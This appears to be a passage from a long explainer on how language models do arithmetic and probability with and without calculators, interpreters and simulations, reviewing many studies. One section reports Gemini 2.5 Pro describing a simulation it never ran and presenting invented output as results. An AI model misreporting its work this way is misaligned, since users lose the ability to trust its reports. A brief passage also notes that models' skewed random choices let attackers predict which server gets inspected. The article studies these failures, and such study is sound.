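Using a program raised accuracy by about 6 points with small numbers and 38 points with large ones. To check whether the large numbers had disrupted the arithmetic or the reasoning, Gao and colleagues compared the written solutions to 25 questions in both versions. In 16, the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had the right method and miscalculated. The other nine suggest that large numbers sometimes disrupt the reasoning too. The drop from 72% to 61% with programs also suggests this, since an interpreter handles seven-digit numbers as easily as single digits. Some questions may also have stopped making sense after a number was changed.

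Most of the benefit came from running the code. When Codex had to write the program and also predict its output, it scored 23.2% on GSM8K, barely better than answering immediately. The model still has to be good at writing programs. An older model with weak coding skills, text-davinci-001, did better with ordinary written reasoning than with programs. Replacing the descriptive variable names with random characters lowered accuracy on several tasks, even though names make no difference to the interpreter. The names seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for.

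### The 2023 comparison at Google

A year later, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) reported much weaker gains in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*. They ran 342 experiments with four models and two tools, a calculator and Google Search. The models weren't specially trained to use tools and learned from a few examples in the prompt. On average, tools didn't improve accuracy on the arithmetic tasks or the knowledge tasks. They also didn't help more on questions with larger numbers, and with the smallest model, Flan-UL2, the tool helped more on the easier questions.

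The difference lies partly in what the researchers compared the tools with. Many earlier papers had used one model, one set of examples and few alternatives. A common alternative was to keep the tool format but switch the tool off, so the model had to fill in the calculator's answer itself. This can handicap a model that would do better by reasoning freely. Jacovi and colleagues tested both this format and free reasoning, and neither was consistently better. They also wrote new examples, since the published ones might have been in the models' training data, and repeated each test with three, five and seven examples.

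Their averages combine results that varied by dataset. On GSM8K, a calculator method did best for three of the four models, but on DROP, which asks for numerical answers based on a passage of text, the best method for all four models used no tool.

The two results are more compatible than they look. Jacovi and colleagues tested a calculator, which handles one expression at a time, whereas PAL hands the whole chain of calculations to an interpreter. Gao and colleagues noted that a calculator had added only 2.3 points to Codex's score on GSM8K in earlier work. Jacovi and colleagues also used the original GSM8K numbers, so there were few arithmetic errors to fix. PAL's large gain was on GSM-Hard, which Jacovi and colleagues didn't test.

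In the comparison, GPT-3 was given five examples in the prompt and read an average of about 1,400 prompt tokens per question without a tool, 3,500 when it called the calculator while answering, and 7,500 when it used the calculator to check a finished answer. In a sample of failures, about 80% of the errors in using the calculator came from giving it a wrong input, and the other 20% came from drawing a wrong conclusion from a correct result. Jacovi (2024), in *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, suggested that training models to use tools was more promising than showing them examples, and developers have since made such training routine.

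### What reasoning models can do unaided

Reasoning models have changed the comparison, because they can calculate for much longer without a tool. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't manage more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's figure would imply about one error in 10,000 steps, and a model with 99.5% accuracy per step would have almost no chance of completing 2,176 steps without an error.

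Multiplication is harder than addition because the work grows faster as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, and multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225, while the number of columns in an addition grows only in proportion to the length. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and all the models failed at 15.

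Zeros also affect accuracy. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy depends strongly on the product of the total digit count and the non-zero digit count. That product is 64 for 4,738 × 6,291 and 16 for 4,000 × 6,000, although both problems have eight digits.

In 2026 a frontier model can often do everyday sums without a calculator, and the worked example above is well within its range. Long numbers are still a problem. When Bie and colleagues tested models on addition, most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. These were 2025 models told to write only the answer, though other prompts didn't significantly improve the results. Newer models can probably handle longer numbers. Models from Google and OpenAI had already won medals at international mathematics competitions at the time, so skill at advanced mathematics is little guarantee of getting a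 long sum right.

### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that there is a limit to how far written reasoning can go on such tasks. They tested 12 models on eight kinds of problem in which one wrong step ruins the result. In the main one, a puzzle, the model reordered a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. In another, ArithChain, the model applied a chain of 5 to 50 additions, subtractions and multiplications, keeping only the remainder after division by a million. The rest involved simple state machines, logic circuits, tracing code, fixing software bugs, navigating websites and querying databases.

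The "horizon" is the number of steps at which a model's unaided accuracy falls to 50%. On the swapping puzzle, it ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% unaided and 76–94% with a program that finds the shortest solution. On ArithChain, GPT-4o had a horizon of 24 steps, and a tool raised its accuracy from 26% to 88%.

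Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o they estimate the chance of an error at step $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d) = 0.02 + 0.001\,d$$

At a constant error rate of 2% per step, accuracy would fall to 50% after about 35 steps, but because the error rate rises, it does so after 22. If the task requires 95% accuracy, the formula allows only two or three steps. The researchers suggest that the model's attention to earlier steps becomes more diluted as the text grows, and that this is a limit of the architecture. In support, they found that a prompt encouraging longer reasoning added only about 1 point. Telling the model exactly how many swaps it needed added 4 to 7 points, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions added 0.9 points on the longer puzzles.

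This is good evidence that accuracy falls as procedures get longer, but much weaker evidence that more reasoning stops helping. Showing that would require varying the amount of reasoning on the same problems, and a sentence of encouragement is a weak way to do that. The study ran o3 and o3-mini only at medium effort. Even so, the four reasoning models solved 37–42% of the longer puzzles and the other eight 17–35%, which suggests training in reasoning does help. A cap of 8,192 tokens on visible output may also have cut off some of the longest attempts. The claim about architecture rests partly on training a single small model.

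The size of the gap between models with and without the tool also needs careful interpretation, because it includes planning as well as calculation. The solver is exact, and it both finds the sequence of swaps and carries it out. An ordinary calculator would leave the planning to the model.

The horizon depends on the kind of procedure as well as on the model, so 31 steps is not a general limit. GPT-5's 2,176 additions are about 70 times as many, at a stricter standard of accuracy. A long sum can be split into parts and added in any order, while each swap depends on the arrangement left by the one before.

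A tool can also help on problems short of the horizon. On puzzles that needed ten swaps or fewer, GPT-4o scored 94% with the solver and 88% without it. On the longest puzzles, it scored 82% with the solver and 7% without it. The solver made no mistakes, so the remaining failures were the model's own errors, such as badly formatted requests and miscopied solutions.

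## Computing probabilities with code

A calculator can evaluate an expression like 4,738 × 6,291 as it stands, but a question about probabilities usually has to be turned into arithmetic first. The model has to work out which numbers to multiply, which products to add and what to divide by. A program can do only the arithmetic, or it can also do much of this setup.

### One small network, three ways

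Suppose an event G has probability 0.40. A second event, P, has probability 0.22 if G is true and 0.87 if G is false. Events linked like this form a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. How likely is P? And if P is true, how likely is G?

P can happen with G or without it. Writing Pr for probability, since P is already the name of an event,

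$$\Pr(P) = 0.40 \times 0.22 + 0.60 \times 0.87 = 0.088 + 0.522 = 0.61$$

Only 0.088 of that 0.61 comes from cases where G is true, so

$$\Pr(G \mid P) = \frac{0.088}{0.61} \approx 0.144$$

Learning that P is true lowers the probability of G from 40% to about 14%, because P is much more common when G is false.

A two-line Python program does the same thing exactly and prints 0.61 and 0.144, but whoever wrote it had to know the formula.

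A simulation doesn't need the formula. It makes up thousands of cases that follow the stated probabilities, then counts:

```python
import random
p_true = g_and_p = 0
for _ in range(10000):
    g = random.random() < 0.40
    p = random.random() < (0.22 if g else 0.87)
    if p:
        p_true += 1
        if g:
            g_and_p += 1
print(p_true / 10000, g_and_p / p_true)
```

Each call to random.random() returns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it has a 40% chance of being below 0.40. The last line divides the number of cases where both events were true by the number where P was true, so the program doesn't need Bayes' rule.

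The price is some random error. For a probability $p$ estimated from $n$ draws, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005$$

so most runs will put P somewhere between 0.60 and 0.62. The estimate for G uses only the 6,100 or so cases in which P was true, and its error is also about 0.005. A hundred times as many draws would make both errors ten times smaller.

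Simulation is less efficient when the evidence is rare. In the bank clerk's fraud problem, the filter flags only about 6% of payments, so simulating 10,000 payments produces about 585 flagged ones. The standard error on the 15% answer is then about 1.5 percentage points.

### How much of the inference to hand over

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, measured how much different kinds of program help. The network above is part of an example from their benchmark, BLInD, which contains networks of 2 to 10 true-or-false events. Each problem states all the probabilities in plain sentences and asks a question that involves every event in the network. They tested models on 100 questions of each size and counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.01 of the exact value. GPT-4 got these results:

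| Method | 2 events | 5 events | 10 events | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 78% | 25% | 7% | 29% |
| Plain Python | 100% | 58% | 7% | 48% |
| Simulation in Python | 100% | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| ProbLog | 99% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

With ten events, plain Python was no better than written reasoning. GPT-4 could read the problems but failed at deriving the formula from the network. When Nafar and colleagues asked it only to list the probabilities, or only to list which events depended on which, it made no mistakes at any problem size.

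That step quickly gets harder as the number of events grows. Ten true-or-false events have 1,024 possible combinations, and answering a question about two of them requires summing the probabilities of every combination of the other eight. Shortcuts exist, but the model has to find them and keep track of the intermediate results. Plain Python does the multiplying and adding, but only after the model has done all this.

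In a simulation, the model only has to write code that describes how the events come about. It writes a line or two for each event, with causes before effects, so the program's length is proportional to the number of events rather than the number of combinations of outcomes. The program then estimates the probability by counting simulated cases, so the model doesn't need to derive a formula.

ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, takes over even more. The two-event problem looks like this:

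```
0.40::g.
0.22::p :- g.
0.87::p :- \+g.
evidence(p).
query(g).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and "\\+" means "not". The first three lines restate the problem, and the last two give the observed event and the user's question. ProbLog then does all the inference, so the model's task is close to translation.

Delegating more of the computation to code helps only if the model can write the language the code requires. Llama 3 did worse with ProbLog than with plain Python on two-event networks (90% against 100%), mainly because some of its ProbLog programs didn't run. Only 62% of the ProbLog programs that GPT-3.5 wrote for ten-event networks ran.

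Simulation and ProbLog also improve less on plain Python when the inference is short, because the formula is then easy to write down. On a second set of problems, with more natural wording and at most four events, GPT-4 got 64% right with written reasoning, 96% with plain Python, 98% with simulation and 97% with ProbLog.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and didn't reason at length before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how well newer models update their beliefs on their own and what code adds.

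They began with the more basic question of whether the probabilities a model states obey the laws of probability. The classic test is whether those probabilities allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.5 on the only alternative. They should then be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $1, so they are certain to lose $0.10. Such a set of bets exists only if the stated probabilities break the laws of probability.

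Filbry and colleagues checked three requirements, with ten scenarios for each:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- A broad event is at least as likely as a narrower one that it includes.
- Two wordings of the same event get the same probability.

The scenarios came from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers violated the requirement in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It also gave Russia an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of the Donbass region at the end of October, but only a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of it.

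When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed in one of 30 scenarios. These models can apply the rules when the conversation includes their earlier answers.

The test counts any difference, however small, as a failure. This inflates the failure rates for separate conversations, because the models' answers vary a little at random from one conversation to the next. One pair of questions also isn't really equivalent, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But random variation of one or two percentage points doesn't explain probabilities that add up to 123%.

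A scaffold may collect a program's inputs through separate calls to the model, and those probabilities may be inconsistent. Asking for them in one conversation would help, as would having the program check that they add up, but neither would make them accurate. For example, a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain are coherent estimates, but on a typical day in a desert the chance of rain is far lower.

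### Updating on evidence, with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues then gave models two tasks that require updating on one piece of evidence after another. In both, they compared the models with an "oracle", a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same evidence.

In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can say exactly how much the answer "yes, it swims" should favour a penguin over a duck, so the oracle uses the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal. Comparing the model with the oracle therefore tests whether the model's overall belief agrees with its separate judgments.

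The correct answers in ProteinWorld don't depend on the model being tested. Each of its five invented worlds has eight kinds of protein with made-up names, eight hidden attributes and six laboratory experiments. The prompt states all the probabilities, and the model has to estimate how likely each protein is after each result.

To measure how far the model's probabilities are from the oracle's, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

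$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_\theta p_{\text{oracle}}(\theta)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{model}}(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ runs over the possible proteins or animals. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and it becomes very large when the model assigns almost no probability to something that is still possible according to the oracle. Penalizing this is sensible because, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis whose probability reaches zero stays at zero whatever evidence follows.

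Without reasoning, all five models did badly at both tasks. To measure how much this hurt their results, the researchers let a second oracle choose its own questions and experiments. It ended up putting over 30 percentage points more probability on the right answer than the models did.

In a smaller ProteinWorld problem, four proteins start out equally likely, and an experiment measures one attribute as −1.47. In the protein Xylocorein, that attribute averages −0.78 with a variance of 0.43, so the reading is quite ordinary. In Nebulase, it averages 0.94 with a variance of 0.81, and the reading is about 29 times less likely. The reading makes the other two proteins practically impossible. The correct posterior is 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave them 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the two correctly and ruled out the others, but it treated 29-to-1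 evidence as less than 2 to 1.

With reasoning, the same model got exactly 96.7% and 3.3%. It wrote out the formula for the bell curve, calculated each likelihood and divided by the total. All three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the oracle on the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched it throughout. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

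The remaining mistakes on the simple version were arithmetic errors and answers cut off when the models ran out of reasoning budget. The models also kept checking correct answers for thousands of tokens. Filbry and colleagues didn't try code on this version, but a few lines of it would do the same calculation with far less computation.

The results for 20 Questions complicate the lesson from BLInD. In an earlier system, BED-LLM, the model suggests animals and questions and estimates how likely a "yes" would be for each animal. Outside software then turns those estimates into beliefs and calculates how informative each question would be. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt that told the model to follow the whole procedure in its reasoning. The single prompt did just as well with three current reasoning models. Handing the inference to software helps when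 the model would otherwise get it wrong, and these models no longer get it wrong for a short list of animals.

### The simulation that never ran

The hard version of ProteinWorld can't be solved with a formula. The attributes depend on each other in curved, non-linear ways, and each experiment gives a noisy reading that depends on several of them. Many different combinations of attributes could have produced the same reading, so the likelihood is an average over all of them:

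$$p(y \mid \theta) = \int p(y \mid a)\,p(a \mid \theta)\,da$$

where $y$ is the reading and $a$ is the full set of hidden attributes. This integral has no exact solution on paper. The usual approach is to simulate many sets of attributes for each protein and average the results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out without any prompting. It set up the problem correctly, noted that the integral had no closed form and chose simulation. But it had no way to run one. It described drawing the samples anyway, and then reported probabilities as if they had come out of the simulation. For a problem with four proteins and two readings, the answers were:

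| Protein | Oracle | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 37.2% | 10.2% | 54.6% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 26.6% | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 21.4% | 0.8% | 45.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 14.8% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

The invented output is worse than an admitted guess, because a reader would reasonably trust a simulation more. When told not to simulate, Gemini stopped inventing output but still got the answer wrong. It replaced the attributes with their averages and ruled out two proteins as sources of the readings, giving them zero probability when they should have had 42% between them. This answer was less accurate than the one with the invented simulation, with a KL divergence of nearly 5 compared with about 1.1.

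Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote the program it had only described before. The program drew a million sets of attributes for each protein, in the right order, and averaged the likelihoods. Both the KL divergence and the gap in finding the right protein fell close to zero over all the hard worlds.

The program probably didn't cause the small differences that remain in the table. With a million draws, its random error should be around 0.1 percentage points, while the largest difference is 1.4 points. The oracle for the hard version is also a simulation, so some of the error may come from the oracle.

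This is strong evidence that code can repair the failure, but it comes from one model and one family of artificial problems. At least one model, Gemma 4 31B, recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to a rough approximation instead of inventing the output.

### Why models make bad dice

A model that runs the simulation in its own text has to make up the random draws, and models are bad at producing numbers with the right frequencies, even for distributions they can describe correctly.

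In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 standard distributions, then tested whether each set of numbers could plausibly have come from its distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median model passed for one of the 15 distributions and the best passed for six. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed for none.

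A model that writes random numbers in one long list can use the earlier numbers to balance the later ones. This improves the overall frequencies, but the draws are no longer independent. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that some lists repeated the same pattern every ten numbers.

Language models can't produce random numbers, even though software picks each token at random, because it picks according to the probabilities that the model assigns. To draw a fair digit from 0 to 9, the model would have to give each digit 10%. Gu and colleagues looked at these probabilities directly and found that Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit and 31% on another. The same model before its final stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Those stages may teach the model to settle on one good answer, which is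 usually what a user wants, but not when the user asks for a random number. Reasoning first doesn't solve the problem, because the model often settles on a number in its reasoning and then copies it out.

Gu and colleagues also showed how attackers could exploit this. They asked models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If every server were equally likely to be inspected, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time, so an attacker who noticed could attack D and succeed 99.9% of the time.

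Skewed draws bias a simulation's estimate. Suppose a model simulating the two-event network writes G as true in 70% of cases instead of 40%. Its estimate for P will settle at about 0.42 instead of 0.61. Writing out more cases reduces random error but not this bias.

A random-number generator can supply the randomness that a language model can't produce itself. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to convert it into a draw from another distribution, which is an ordinary calculation. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters did this well enough to pass the tests for both fair digits and the bell curve.

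*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn et al., 2025) applied the same idea to biased coins. Llama 3.1 70B was good at judging whether 100 flips had come from a particular coin, but its own flips were off by about 20 percentage points on average. The researchers drew flips from a fair coin outside the model and asked the model only whether to accept or reject each one. To imitate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it should accept every head and 43% of the tails. The average error fell to about 6 points. Some bias remains because the model must still choose randomly which tails to accept.

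Code removes that last choice too, but the random number generator needs a new seed for each run. The seed is the number the generator starts from, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Gu and colleagues found that when Gemini models wrote a new program for every draw, the result was always the same number, apparently because the software running the code reset the seed each time. Telling the models to set the seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction.

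A fixed seed does little harm in a single large simulation. Gemini's ProteinWorld program used one, and its million draws still differed from each other. But running that program again would give the same answer, so agreement between the two runs would not indicate the size of the random error.

### Probabilities that nobody has stated

Unlike most real questions, the problems in BLInD and ProteinWorld state every prior and likelihood. Code needs those numbers, but the program will still run if the model supplies bad ones or leaves out the prior.

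Forecasting is a good test of what happens when a model has to estimate probabilities from text. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. It searches the web for up to ten steps, and after each step the model writes down its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model updates its probability by reading the new evidence and stating a new number, without calculating anything with Bayes' rule, despite the system's name.

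One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. In one run, the model's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% after the model found that the US president had ordered the gulf renamed and that Google Maps had changed its label. By Bayes' rule, this jump means the new evidence was about 35 times as likely if the answer was yes as if it was no. The model's reasoning included no such figure and no argument for one. The forecast stayed at 65% for several more steps, but the model submitted 28%, on the grounds that WorldAtlas used static map images that would take years to update. Most of the evidence for that had been available earlier in the run. The answer turned out to be no, and four other runs of the same question missed the point about the static maps.

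These jumps look like an obvious job for code. Murphy tried this on 80 questions, using the same search results for every method. For each search result, a model (Gemini 3 Flash) rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer were yes, and separately how typical it would be if the answer were no. A program then combined the ratings:

$$\log\frac{b_T}{1-b_T} = \log\frac{b_0}{1-b_0} + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{r_t(\text{yes}) + 0.5}{r_t(\text{no}) + 0.5}$$

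Here $b_0$ is the prior, $b_T$ is the final probability, and $r_t$ is the rating for search result $t$. If the ratios were true likelihood ratios and $\alpha$ were 1, this would be Bayes' rule. A smaller $\alpha$ gives each piece of evidence less weight, which is useful because news articles often repeat each other. Suppose three articles based on the same press release each get an 8 for yes and a 4 for no. Starting from 50%, the formula with $\alpha$ at 1 treats them as independent evidence and gives 87%. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, it gives 66%, close to the 65% that one article would give at full weight.

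Murphy scored the forecasts on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The prior alone, which was the market price where there was one and 50% otherwise, scored 63.1. The best version of the explicit calculation scored 65.7, and the model's own updates scored 70.4. The explicit calculation scored lower than the model's own updates even though it had the advantage that Murphy chose the best $\alpha$ using the same 80 questions. In one version the best $\alpha$ was zero, which means the program did best when it ignored everything the search had found.

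The program did the arithmetic correctly, but a typicality rating is a poor substitute for a likelihood, and a fixed discount is a crude way to handle overlapping articles. A model that reads all the evidence together can detect that three articles share one source. Exact updating can't make up for poor inputs, but this doesn't count against Bayes' rule as a norm, and a stronger model might give better ratings.

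The forecaster's own judgment helped modestly. On a larger set of 400 questions, the forecaster scored 73.3, while a baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, without a language model, scored 69.9. Writing down the evidence and the current probability at each step added 3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 with Gemini 3 Flash, but had no clear effect with GPT-5.4.

Even when the inputs are guesses, code can show how much each guess affects the result. If the 0.22 in the two-event network were a judgment that could lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40, rerunning the exact program over that range would put the probability of G given P between 7% and 23%. A model that reported this range would be more useful than one that reported 14.4%.

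## Choosing what to compute

ProbLog helped GPT-4 with large networks because the model no longer had to derive the formula. With a calculator or a Python interpreter, the model still has to derive it, and neither tool can detect a formulation error because neither receives the question. Code can therefore run without errors and still compute the wrong quantity.

### Two machines and a missing number

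In a factory, machine A makes 60% of the items and machine B makes 40%. The defect rate is 5% for A and 3% for B. If an inspector finds a defective item, how likely is it to have come from A?

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DIAG*, report that a small model compared the two defect rates directly and answered 5/8. Written as a program, its reasoning would be:

```python
rate_a, rate_b = 0.05, 0.03
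print(rate_a / (rate_a + rate_b))
```

This prints 0.625 and no error message. The right calculation weights each defect rate by the machine's share of production:

$$P(A \mid \text{defective}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.03} = \frac{0.030}{0.042} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71.4\%$$

The program makes the same mistake as the one that rated the bank clerk's flagged payment as almost certainly fraudulent. The mistake is harder to notice here because the answer is only 9 percentage points off and 62.5% sounds reasonable. The shortcut gives the correct answer when the machines make equal numbers of items. But if A made 1% of the items and B made 99%, the correct answer would be 0.0005/0.0302, or about 1.7%, and the program would still print 0.625.

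The small model did check its work. It added 5/8 and 3/8, got 1, and concluded that the answer was consistent. But for any positive numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{b}{a+b} = 1$$

so this check passes whatever $a$ and $b$ stand for. A useful check has to be able to fail. For example, the probability that an item came from A, averaged over defective and sound items, must equal A's share of production. The shortcut gives 62.5% for defective items and 49.5% for sound ones. Since 4.2% of all items are defective, the average is about 50%, when it should be 60%.

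Error messages can draw attention away from this kind of mistake. In a case from *Grading the Grader* (2026), an agent needed a p-value to test a claim about how much more often higher-quality blades pass inspection. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test were true. The agent's program ran a one-sided test, which counts extreme results in only one direction, got 0.006, and crashed on a later line. The agent fixed the crash but kept the one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives 0.012.

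### Programs that use the wrong concept

Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, examined whether the programs that models write are based on the right mathematical ideas. They sorted programs from five models into six classes. Three classes count as grounded in mathematics: programs that call a library function, need only basic arithmetic, or rebuild a library function from scratch. The other three are brute-force searches, disorganised code, and programs that only return an answer the model has already reached.

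On ASDiv, a set of school word problems, the ungrounded share ranged from 7% for Qwen2.5 to 43% for Llama 3.1. The researchers also tested three of the models on MATH500, which has harder problems. There, the share of programs that called a library function fell by half, and the share of brute-force and answer-only programs doubled.

A program can run correctly and still compute the wrong quantity. Al-Khalili and colleagues read 20 library-calling programs written by Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 to find out why the models did badly. Eighteen called the wrong concept, and the other two miscopied information from the question. Llama 3.1 also sometimes wrote code for the greatest common divisor when the problem needed the least common multiple, or the reverse. Suppose two buses leave a station together, and one then leaves every 12 minutes and the other every 18. They next leave together after 36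 minutes, the least common multiple. A program that computed the greatest common divisor instead would run without error and return 6.

Brute force, however, can be sound. A program that tries 1, 2, 3 minutes and up until it reaches a number that both intervals divide will also find 36. On MATH500, Qwen2.5's brute-force programs were right 60.2% of the time and its library-calling programs 48.6%, though the two groups probably covered different problems. The six classes therefore describe a program's method, not whether it computes the right thing. The worst results also came from small, older models, whereas GPT-4o-mini got 90.5% right when it called a library function on ASDiv.

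### Right answers with gaps in the argument

With stronger models, the code and the final answer can both be right while the argument between them has a hole. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, collected 1,679 competition problems for which, in GPT-5's judgment, Python is helpful but can't do the whole job. Seven models solved 1,000 of them with and without a code interpreter. The researchers used four measures, and applied the last three only to problems with correct final answers:

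- Accuracy is the share of final answers that are right.
- For the win rate, GPT-5 reads both solutions in random order and scores each for errors of logic, unjustified assumptions, poor strategy and faulty algebra. The solution with the lower error score wins.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that have no counterpart in the model's solution.
- A process reward model, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics, rates each step of the solution.

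| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Miss rate without code | Miss rate with code | Judge prefers solution with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 45.7% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 38.8% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 47.3% |
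| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% | 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 50.9% | 52.8% | 58.6% |

Code raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average and by 19.3 points for o4-mini. But with code, every model's solutions skipped more of the reference steps, and the judge preferred the solutions without code for five of the seven models. The average process reward model score fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. Models made fewer arithmetic errors with code, but nearly all of them made more errors of logic, assumption and strategy. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the underlying problem "tool-induced myopia", meaning that access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute.

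One problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs, with the products of two pairs adding up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a program to search up to some limit, found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and took this as strong evidence that there were no others. The answer is right, but the program did not check sets above the limit, so it could not show that the list was complete.

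A short argument closes the gap. If the smallest number is $n$, no pair has a product above $(n+4)(n+5)$, and the other two products add up to at least $n(n+3)+(n+1)(n+2)$. A solution therefore requires

$$2n^2 + 6n + 2 \le n^2 + 9n + 20$$

which simplifies to $(n-6)(n+3) \le 0$, so $n$ can be at most 6. With this bound, a search over six starting numbers is a complete proof.

### Whether a fuller solution means better reasoning

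Gemini's solution does break the norm of valid calculation, because its conclusion doesn't follow from its search. A pattern can hold for many cases and still fail later. For example, the formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39 but not for 40.

However, the measures also penalise solutions just for being short. Checking every case in a finite list is as valid as a derivation, but it will miss most of the reference steps. The problems require only an answer, so a model has little reason to write out a full proof, and a reasoning model may have worked through steps that don't appear in the solution the judge reads. The process reward model's scores are also doubtful. When the models worked without code, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0% and GPT-5 only 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems.

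The judge also preferred the solutions with code for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models trade reasoning quality for accuracy. In most models, solutions with more tool calls tended to be weaker, but harder problems probably require more calls and leave more steps to skip.

The researchers also read 70 correct solutions, the ten from each model that their measures had marked as most suspicious, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because the solutions were selected this way, they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. There is good evidence that code leads models to leave gaps in their written solutions, but much weaker evidence that it makes them reason worse overall.

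Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a one-sentence instruction to treat code results only as helpful hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the original code-assisted ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

The second remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. For each training problem, the better answer came from GPT-4.1 with the extra sentence in its prompt. To produce the worse answer, the model rewrote part of the better one to rely on code output and skip steps. Both answers had the same results, so the training could reward only how the model reached them. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and the miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%.

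Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The process reward model's score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%. The training may have taught the model to write fuller solutions without making it better at solving problems.

### Wrong tests and wrong targets in data analysis

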